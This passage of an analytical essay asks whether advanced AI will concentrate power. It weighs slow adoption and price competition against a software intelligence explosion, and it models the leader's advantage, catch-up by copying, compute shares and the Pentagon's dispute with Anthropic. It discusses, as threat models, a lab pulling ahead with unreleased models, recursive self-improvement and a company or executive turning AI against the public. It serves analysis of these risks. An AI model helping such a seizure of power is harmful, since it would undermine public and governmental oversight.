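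These claims would be easiest to tell apart if AI stopped improving tomorrow but existing systems kept running. A transfer of rule would become much less likely. Politicians would still have plenty to fight about, because present systems can already do a good deal of people's work. Executives whose standing depends on what they promise to build next would lose much of it, while the owners of data centres, satellites and cloud services would keep most of theirs.

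## The case that competition and slow adoption will keep power spread

Many sceptics expect power to stay spread out even if AI keeps improving quickly. They give two main reasons, and either could be right without the other. The first is that people and institutions adopt new technology slowly, so a company with a remarkable model still has little control over hospitals, courts and factories. The second is that several companies sell much the same product, so customers can switch between them and no company can charge what it likes.

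### Invention, application and adoption

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will transform the economy over decades, as earlier "normal" technologies such as electricity and the internet did. They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent.

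They distinguish invention, which produces new AI methods, from innovation, which turns those methods into products, and adoption, the decision to use those products. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work, gives an example from law. A company trains a better language model, someone builds a legal research tool with it, and someone then has to persuade law firms to use the tool.

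Each stage is slow for a different reason. In a World Bank talk, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan argued that researchers slow down invention by crowding into the same few approaches. Products take time because a model that can do a task often can't do it reliably. AI can pass the bar exam, but that doesn't show it can do a lawyer's daily work. Users then need to learn what a tool is good for, and organisations, laws and customs may have to change before it makes much difference. When factories first got electricity, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor, and the big gains came only after they had rebuilt the factories around many small motors.

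Slow adoption also holds back invention. Self-driving cars took decades partly because they had to learn on real roads. Narayanan thinks AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. If so, a lab can't get very far ahead of its customers, because it needs their experience to improve its models.

Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to the fact that hundreds of millions of people have access to chatbots. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they note that almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. But the same example shows that a developer can remove some barriers quickly. Use of the reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 with software that chose the right model automatically. Air traffic control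 has no such shortcut. Narayanan and Kapoor say it still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

Narayanan said in his talk that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each of those hours about a quarter more productive. More recently, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms still used AI very little or not at all.

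Narayanan and Kapoor think that controlling a model falls far short of controlling the economy. AI does good or harm only when somebody deploys it, and many people have a say in that. A hospital can refuse to let software make diagnoses, an insurer can refuse to cover hospitals that allow it, and a regulator can overrule both. These limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

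The argument is strongest against the possibility that workers gradually lose leverage, because machines would have to replace most workers in most industries. Millions of separate decisions would have to favour machines, and voters would have years to react. The argument is weaker for governments and armies, where one person can order everyone to adopt a system. Air traffic control suggests that governments often fail to modernise even when they want to, but a leader determined to put obedient machines in a few key places wouldn't need to modernise everything else.

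### The small effect on the economy so far

US economic statistics mostly support the sceptics on speed. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) ran the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy with and without the building boom, and estimated that the boom has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending rose above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't add to US GDP. The accompanying rise in share prices has also encouraged people to spend more, and including that spending raises the estimate to about 0.6%. Furman warns that these estimates come from only one model.

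The 0.3% measures the effect of building data centres and leaves out any benefit from using them. Furman believes that use has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a more direct measure. Output per hour grew by roughly 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. But total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain, grew by just 0.07% after adjusting for how hard firms were working their existing staff and machines. Carollo and colleagues also find small effects on productivity and jobs, and think the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI.

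These figures are good evidence that AI hadn't replaced much of the workforce by mid-2026. They are much weaker evidence about the danger of a coup, because a tool for breaking into banks or a fleet of armed drones could make its owner very powerful while adding almost nothing to GDP.

### Why competition might leave the builders with little profit

Narayanan makes the economic case in *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay with Akash Kapur, a fellow at Princeton. The essay starts from a result that economists call the Bertrand paradox. Suppose two companies can each answer a batch of questions for $1 in computing costs, and their answers are equally good. If one charges $2, the other can charge $1.90 and take all the customers. The undercutting stops only when the price reaches $1, and at that price neither company earns back what it spent on training its model.

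Real markets usually avoid this trap because products differ or customers find it hard to switch. Narayanan and Kapur think AI models fit the theory unusually well. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make models that perform similarly, hundreds of public tests make this easy to see, and software can send a customer's questions to whichever model is cheapest. Many customers don't need the best model. Meta offers a low-cost model, Muse Ember, and free open-weight models put further pressure on prices. *Contested Ground* (2025), a consultancy's paper, adds that AI largely lacks the feedback from user data that helped search engines and social networks keep their lead. It also finds that business customers tend to use several suppliers at once.

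Companies that build infrastructure have often done badly out of it. In the late 1990s, telecom companies laid so much fibre that capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices crashed, the industry lost roughly $2 trillion in market value, and it was mostly other companies that later made money from the cheap bandwidth. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI spending between 2025 and 2032, which would be larger relative to the economy than the railway, highway or telecom booms.

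Narayanan and Kapur assume a lower figure of $4 trillion to $8 trillion and calculate what it would take to earn it back over five years with a net profit margin of 5%:

$4 trillion / 5 / 0.05 = $16 trillion a year to $8 trillion / 5 / 0.05 = $32 trillion a year

The upper figure is more than a quarter of world GDP, but it exaggerates the problem because net profit is calculated after subtracting the cost of equipment as it is written off. A firm that makes any net profit over the life of its data centres has therefore recovered what it paid for them. The argument about prices doesn't depend on this calculation.

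In late 2026, OpenAI has flat annualised revenue and large losses, which is roughly what the theory predicts. Neither fact proves much by itself, since revenue can stall for many reasons and a company that expects to grow may choose to lose money. Anthropic, which sells a very similar product, has had its first profitable quarter.

Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan's at Princeton, explains the historical record differently. He thinks railway, electricity and telecom companies failed to keep the profits mainly because governments regulated them. If Narayanan and Kapur are right, competition would restrain AI companies even under a weak government, whereas Kshirsagar's explanation implies that the protection depends on a government able and willing to regulate them.

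### Three suppliers are still very few

Wheeler (2026), in *From Open Internet to Open Intelligence*, argues that the world's AI market is rapidly consolidating around a few dominant firms. This is consistent with what Narayanan and Kapur say about prices, because three companies are enough for a price war. But so few companies can also agree on what they want from government and lobby together against a tax or a safety rule, even while they compete for customers. An oligopoly could therefore have considerable political power without making much profit.

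*Contested Ground* finds that the suppliers of inputs to AI are more concentrated than the companies that sell applications. Cheap models would therefore do little to weaken the companies that make the chips or own the data centres.

Narayanan and Kapur don't expect the developers to accept low profits for ever either. They think the companies will move "up the stack", from selling answers to selling products and services that customers find hard to give up. A system that has stored years of a firm's documents and working methods is much harder to replace than the model inside it. The furthest step would be a "digital worker" embedded in every team, and they see an early example in Anthropic's Claude Tag, released in June 2026. A firm couldn't get rid of such a worker unless its maker let customers move its memory elsewhere. The maker would also be competing for all spending on labour, which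 is far larger than spending on software.

This makes slow adoption less reassuring. A company that takes ten years to reorganise its work around an AI system may take another ten to remove it, so the habits that slow AI's spread today would later make an established supplier hard to replace. Narayanan and Kapur recommend rules on portability and common standards before suppliers become established.

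They also see obstacles to lock-in. Before signing, large customers can insist on the right to leave, and older software companies such as Salesforce and SAP often hold the data that would tie a firm to OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft and Google can add AI to products that most offices already use. The winners may therefore be companies that were powerful before the AI boom. A few companies would still hold most of the power, but a sudden victory for one start-up would be less likely.

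### What a valuation measures

Investors seem to doubt that competition will eliminate all the profits. They valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion after it went public in November 2026. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT was released.

A company's market valuation, its share price multiplied by the number of shares, mostly reflects what investors expect it to earn, adjusted for risk. If investors pay 25 times annual profit, for example, a valuation of $1.75 trillion makes sense for a company that earns $70 billion a year, or one they expect to earn a good deal more later. Anthropic's valuation is therefore evidence that people with money at stake expect it to escape the trap Narayanan and Kapur describe, though not proof, since investors once expected the same of the companies that laid the fibre.

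Anthropic also cannot spend its valuation. Shareholders own the shares, and the price would fall if many of them tried to sell at once. Even if the company could turn the full valuation into cash, the money would cover only about three months of US federal spending. A high valuation does let a company raise money cheaply, buy rivals and pay staff in shares. It can also make a government reluctant to act against the company, because few presidents would choose to end the AI boom. In Furman's model, an end to the boom in both building and share prices would take about half a percentage point off US growth in the first year, which is well short of a recession.

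A company's valuation can fail to reflect the kinds of power that matter most here. Investors are buying an enforceable claim on profits, so they value the company on the assumption that ordinary law will continue. A model that could disable an army's communications might add little to its maker's valuation if the maker could never legally sell it.

### Rockefeller and Ford

Earlier industrialists are a better guide than share prices, because we know how people limited their power. John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880 and used its size to get secret discounts from the railways. No AI company has comparable control of its market. The Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Rockefeller kept shares in the successor companies and became even richer, but he no longer controlled the industry.

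Henry Ford made roughly half the cars sold in the United States in the early 1920s and kept a private force to intimidate union organisers. General Motors overtook his company within about a decade by offering buyers more choice. Michigan voters narrowly rejected Ford for the Senate in 1918, and a strike forced him to accept a union in 1941.

On the evidence of 2026, the heads of the AI companies have less control of their market than Rockefeller or Ford had at his peak, and a rival could overtake any of them much faster than General Motors overtook Ford. The comparison holds only as long as the checks on those two men still work. Ford had to give in to strikers because he couldn't make cars without them, but the owner of a fully automated factory wouldn't have that reason to give in. Standard Oil's lead also didn't help it get further ahead, because its refineries couldn't design better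 refineries.

### What a laboratory can do with its own systems

People who expect an intelligence explosion can accept nearly everything the sceptics say about adoption and still worry, because it is customers who adopt slowly, and a frontier developer can use its own models for research without waiting for them. It already owns or rents the computers, has staff who know the systems well, and needs no hospital or law firm to change its habits. Axios observes that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to transform daily life. This is the situation that Cotra fears, in which one company gets far ahead while everyone else's life goes on much as before.

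Developers are trying to achieve recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI builds its own more capable successors. Axios reports that Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, left to lead OpenAI's work on it. In August 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay called "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". In *At a glance*, a list of their main writings, they describe it as early evidence from two case studies. AI agents could overcome this limit quickly.

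Their deeper objection is that self-improvement would not be enough, because they think the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the laboratory, where a better technical design can't remove them. How far this is true depends on the work. A drug has to go through trials in patients, and a robot factory needs land, metal and electricity. But a computer can check a mathematical proof or test software by itself, and a company could improve very fast at such tasks without any customers. The objection is therefore much stronger against a private robot army than against a private team of machine hackers or AI researchers.

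Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI can greatly surpass well-trained people at some skills useful for seizing power. They predict that it won't meaningfully outperform teams of expert forecasters at predicting events such as elections, or trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, a company that could run thousands of teams as good as the best human one wouldn't need superhuman strategists to seize power.

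*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* concedes in a footnote that the whole normal-technology thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapur likewise accept that a sudden jump in capability would make their economics largely irrelevant, though they consider such a jump highly implausible. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to the original essay, suggests that people like the theory mainly because they want it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the theory is correct.

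In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor make a more important concession, that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from attackers, who can use a new capability without waiting for any organisation to reform itself. They propose to counter attackers by strengthening defences throughout society, an approach they call resilience. For example, tools that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years and have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than intruders do. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to restricting who may have advanced AI, partly because restrictions would give governments lasting control over what people may build and publish.

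Narayanan and Kapoor mostly have criminals and hostile states in mind, but an executive or official who turned a company's best model against the public would be an attacker too. Defenders would then face the problem Cotra describes, that the attacker might be their only supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They admit that resilience also needs competent government, which they think the United States has been bad at providing. A delay of a few months is also tolerable only if the attacker can't do irreversible damage in that time.

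## Whether the leading developer's advantage grows or shrinks

How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Capability has no natural unit, but it could be measured by, for example, how much research a developer's AI systems could do in a day on a given set of computers. Suppose two developers follow the same path, one of them three months ahead. If capability doubles every year, the leader's systems are 2^0.25, or about 1.2, times as capable as the follower's, and most customers wouldn't notice the difference. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them 2^3, or 8, times as capable.

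A lead of a given length has already become somewhat more valuable because the best AI models are improving faster. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, combines dozens of benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It finds that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. A three-month lead was therefore worth about 2 points in the earlier period and nearly 4 in the later one.

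If the doubling time stays constant, the ratio between leader and follower stays constant too, however long the race lasts. A lead grows by itself only when growth is faster than exponential. In a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which Forethought published, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a simple model of this:

E(t) = e^(t^n), with n greater than 1

If both developers grow along the curve e^(t^n) and the leader has a head start of c, the ratio of the leader's size to the follower's is e^((t+c)^n − t^n). For n = 2, this is e^(2ct + c²). With a head start of 0.1, the leader is then about 1.2 times as large as the follower at t = 1 and about 7.5 times as large at t = 10. Under plain exponential growth (n = 1), the ratio would stay at about 1.1. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example has a head start of 1, which gives a ratio of about 20 at t = 1 and 150 at t = 2.

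In this model the follower always reaches each level exactly 0.1 after the leader, but by t = 10 both are growing ten times as fast as at t = 1, so the same lag covers far more growth. The effect is more extreme on a curve that runs to infinity at a fixed date. If the follower is three months behind the leader and twelve months from its own date, the leader is nine months from its date and 12/9, or about 1.3, times as capable. When the follower is four months away, the leader is one month away and 4 times as capable.

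MacAskill and Moorhouse were describing economies, and they chose the formula to illustrate a point rather than fitting it to data. The formula also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. Applying it to AI developers requires knowing whether AI research will grow faster than exponentially and how quickly other developers can copy the leader.

### The condition for a software explosion

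The fullest recent treatment of whether AI research could speed itself up comes from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September paper whose authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They concentrate on the software loop, which has the shortest delays. Their model is a standard one from the economics of innovation:

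dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much each extra researcher adds when many work at once, and it is lower if they duplicate each other's efforts. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

The important quantity is r = λ/β. In the simplest case, λ = 1, the equation implies that A^β rises in proportion to cumulative research, so each doubling of cumulative research yields r = 1/β doublings of software quality. If AI does all the research, software that is twice as good provides twice as many researchers on the same computers, or the same number doing twice as much, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises as the software improves only if λ > β, that is, if r > 1.

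A software-only intelligence explosion requires that each doubling of cumulative research input yield more than one doubling of software capability. If it yields exactly one, progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If it yields less, progress slows even though machines do all the research.

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. All three are above 1, but two of the 90% intervals extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71. There is also a fairly serious reason to think the estimates are too high, because they come from years in which computing power was growing enormously, and some apparent software improvements may have worked only because the computers were bigger. On the other hand, most such estimates leave out improvements that developers make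 after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. If the central estimates are right and nothing else slows progress, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, after which progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

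They don't calculate how this would affect a lead, but it can be worked out from their numbers. A follower three months behind on the same path would at first face software about 1.6 times as good as its own. When the leader completed the ninth doubling, its software would be about 14 times as good as the follower's, and most of that advantage would have appeared in the last few months.

The starting pace may be too fast. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models and found that progress common to the whole field made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or one doubling about every seven months. Starting from that pace, the same nine doublings would take more than two years. But the figure leaves out advances that individual companies kept to themselves, so the best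 company may well have moved faster.

### Computers, experiments and waiting

The calculation leaves out several things that could slow research even with unlimited researchers. The most important is probably computing power for experiments. AI researchers test an idea by training models with it, and an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion would be impossible if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether they have to. Developers already predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller ones, and AI researchers might get better at this.

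Training time is a separate limit on how fast the leading developer can pull ahead. A major training run can take three months or more, and a thousand times as many researchers can't make the same computers finish it a thousand times faster. If developers could not get around this, a three-month lead would be worth about one generation of models, however good the researchers were. But developers can keep improving a model they have already trained, and more efficient methods would shorten the runs.

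A lack of training data could also slow research, though probably less in AI than in biology, because an AI system can change a model, see whether the change helped and learn from the result.

In a July note on the economics of AI self-improvement, METR (2026), a group that tests what AI systems can do, reviews the likely bottlenecks. It finds no overwhelming evidence for any of them and concludes that an extended and rapid acceleration remains possible. The most uncertain part of the calculation is how much the discovery of better methods speeds up as models improve. AI companies have data that would help estimate this, but have published only some of it.

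Their publications suggest that the feedback was real but still weak in the first half of 2026. Anthropic said its research and development as a whole had sped up by "well short of" a factor of two. In another July note, METR (2026) explains that this can be true even if individual researchers get more than twice as much done, because research also depends on computing power. The note's author guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive before overall progress doubled, and that this could happen within a year or so. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only about 1.15 times as fast.

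These estimates may soon be out of date. Chan and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic was measuring its own work, and AI probably completed the easier tasks, which would make up less than 26% of the work's value. Still, the share rose so quickly that it is hard to predict what it will be a year later.

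### A simple model of catching up

So far the follower has learned nothing from the leader, which is plainly false of real AI companies. Let G be the natural logarithm of the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's. Suppose the leader's own research makes it grow faster by d a year, and the follower closes the gap at a yearly rate k by copying. Then

dG/dt = d − kG

and the gap settles where the two effects balance, at G = d/k.

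Some invented numbers show how much the leader's advantage depends on k. With d = 1, the ratio would grow by a factor of 2.7 every year without copying. If k = 2, copying alone would halve the log gap about every four months, and the ratio settles at e^0.5, or about 1.6. If k = 0.5, halving the gap would take about 17 months, and the ratio settles at e^2, or about 7.4.

Even if copying is slow, the gap keeps growing only if d keeps rising faster than k. That could happen if one company had an intelligence explosion and the others couldn't see what it was doing. If AI sped up copying as much as invention, d/k and the gap would stay the same. Much of the disagreement about whether there will be a single winner is therefore about whether AI will help more with inventing things or with working out what others have invented.

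### What helps followers and what holds them back

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up by copying them, which it can do in several ways. Knowing that something can be done helps a great deal. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, some of them using several times less computing power for training. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information was public.

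Knowledge also spreads through published papers, open-weight models and researchers who change jobs, but these channels don't especially favour developers who are behind. The leader reads the same papers and can hire researchers from its followers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

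Training on a stronger model's answers helps followers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens from Claude. About 4 billion tokens from DeepSeek's R1 were enough to give smaller models much of its reasoning ability. Epoch AI thinks the method could cut the computing power a follower needs by several times, but probably not by ten. It works less well for smaller copies. On a hard mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8%, a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

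The leader can make it harder for others to catch up. It can stop publishing its research, and it can keep its best model for itself or for selected customers, so that nobody else can collect the model's answers. US export controls also hold back Chinese developers by limiting the chips they can buy, though some get around this by smuggling chips or renting them abroad. Even a follower that learned a rival's methods on the day of release might need three months to train a model with them.

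Automating AI research would also close one of the oldest ways for rivals to catch up, which is hiring the leader's staff. Rivals could not hire away the AI systems doing the research, and as those systems take over the work, the humans who leave will know less about how it was done. Theft would become more important, since anyone who copied the model's parameters would have the leader's whole automated research staff.

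### How close the models are

The leading AI companies have caught up with one another quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus took it in February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. ProPakistani notes that Anthropic had gone more than a year without the lead, so a company can evidently be behind for that long and still regain first place.

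People who use the models find them hard to tell apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a site where visitors compare two answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. On the chess scale that inspired these ratings, a 22-point gap means people would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53% of the time. DeepSeek had 1,424 points, and people would prefer its answer to Anthropic's about 39% of the time. However, votes on everyday questions are a poor test of research ability, so models with similar ratings may differ a great deal at designing experiments.

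Open-weight models are further behind, but still close. Epoch AI earlier estimated that they lagged the best closed models by three months on average, and its later analysis found a lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. For example, Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 three days later.

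The true lag of open models may be longer than four months. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting for this would raise the estimate to seven or eight months. The lag was also about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and Epoch AI's estimates of that gap have ranged from four to 14 months.

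Customers have nevertheless begun to use open models for serious work. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that hardly anybody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but that by August 2026 GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. Each customer who switches leaves the leader with less money for computers.

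This evidence suggests that trailing developers catch up quickly, at least under the conditions of the last two years. It is weaker evidence about a software explosion, because humans still directed most of the research in those years and could carry it from one company to another.

### Who has the computing power

Mertens and colleagues' findings suggest that a developer's lead depends more on computing power than on private methods. Some companies have private methods that matter, and among smaller models the most efficient developer got about 60 times as much from its computing power as small developers typically did. At the frontier, though, computing power alone explained 80% to 90% of the difference in performance. The best models of early 2025 used about 5,000 times as much computing power as the best models of two years before, and this increase far outweighed any gain from better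 methods. A leader with better methods but only ordinary computing power would therefore not have kept its lead for long.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of the five largest developers was using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The estimates combine the computing power used for research and for serving customers.

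| Developer | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind was well within the margin of error, and the fifth-ranked developer had more than a third as much as the first. Nothing here suggests that one company is pulling ahead of the other four.

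The gap between these companies and everyone else may be widening. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI chips at 10% to 15%, and the share of all five companies at probably less than half. However, OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power every year while the world total has tripled. As a naive illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20% and both grew at OpenAI's pace. They would then have 40% after about two and a half years and roughly 80% after five. But spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and once the leaders use most of the supply, their computing power can grow only as fast as chip production does.

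OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computers. Five cloud companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Renting could help or hurt a leader. A cloud company that competes with its customer, as Google does with Anthropic, might prefer to keep its chips for itself. But a developer that has fallen behind may earn more by renting its computers to the leader, which can shift computing power towards the leader within months. SpaceXAI, for example, agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic the whole of its first Colossus data centre for up to $15 billion a year, along with part of the second.

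The figures clearly suggest that China's gap with the United States will last. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* finds that China's share has been falling.

### Research efficiency and unreleased models

The best evidence that the loop is getting stronger comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments. It uses eight research problems like those frontier developers work on, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The AI system chose the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every case, did the programming. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, gave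 them the same coding agent and limits, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it reached the same score in less than half the computing time. It cost $282 per attempt on average, against $9,123 for a human. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. This matters for the argument about computing power because a developer whose AI chooses experiments twice as well gets as much from its chips as if they ran twice as fast.

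There are good reasons not to extend that curve very far. The quality of the models' final results, however long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration. The models have become much quicker at reaching good answers but only gradually better at finding superb ones. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, as it usually is in real research, efficiency fell by about half, though with so few problems this could be chance. They also found no truly new idea in any of the models' submissions, but the human experts didn't produce one either.

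A stronger feedback loop between AI models and AI research doesn't automatically favour the leading developer. Jaffe and Sherburn tested models that anyone could pay to use. A competitor who pays for Opus 5.5 gets the same help with choosing experiments as Anthropic does, unless Anthropic's terms or safeguards prevent it. Released models therefore speed up the whole field, and they help weaker companies more, because those companies have fewer good researchers.

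The leading developer's advantage comes from using its models before it releases them. If research efficiency doubles every three months, a developer that uses a new model privately for three months gets twice as much out of each experiment as a rival using the best model on sale. Today this gain applies to only part of the research, and its effect on overall progress is much smaller than a factor of two. But developers have a reason to delay release longer as the models become more useful to them, and Anthropic has already held Mythos Preview back from general sale on safety grounds.

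Mythos did not obviously speed up Anthropic's progress. Epoch AI had published no official score for it, but Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that outside estimates placed it on the existing trend of Epoch AI's index. Todd thinks AI had made researchers noticeably more productive but had not yet caused a large acceleration. If a company began to pull ahead using models it never released, rankings of released models would still show a close race.

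## Whether an AI company could escape control by its government

A company that pulled ahead with models it never released would still have offices, staff and data centres in some country, and that country's government might object. Some people find this reassuring because they think the government would notice a company growing too strong and could use courts, police and soldiers against it, delay its chip deliveries or cut off its electricity. Others expect the government to lose the ability or the will to do these things. It might come to depend on the company, as Cotra fears, or its leader might decide to work with the company's executives.

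The US government is currently in a very strong position relative to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, rent nearly all their computers, so officials could stop either of them by giving orders to a few cloud companies. In 2026 the Trump administration began to use its powers over AI developers, mostly against Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Department of Defense, which the administration has renamed the Department of War, began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025. Six months later it insisted on being free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department believed that private suppliers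 should not decide how it uses the technology it buys, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. In early March the department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. It then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

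Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, with opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports her finding that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* notes that the government conceded that Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic had no statutory basis. In Washington, a federal appeals court panel upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had ample grounds to see a security risk in relying on Claude.

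Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

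So far, neither side has clearly won. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems, and no court has questioned its right to choose its suppliers. Anthropic has kept both restrictions and may still sell to defence contractors for their other work. A judge stopped the attempt to cut the company off from a large part of American business.

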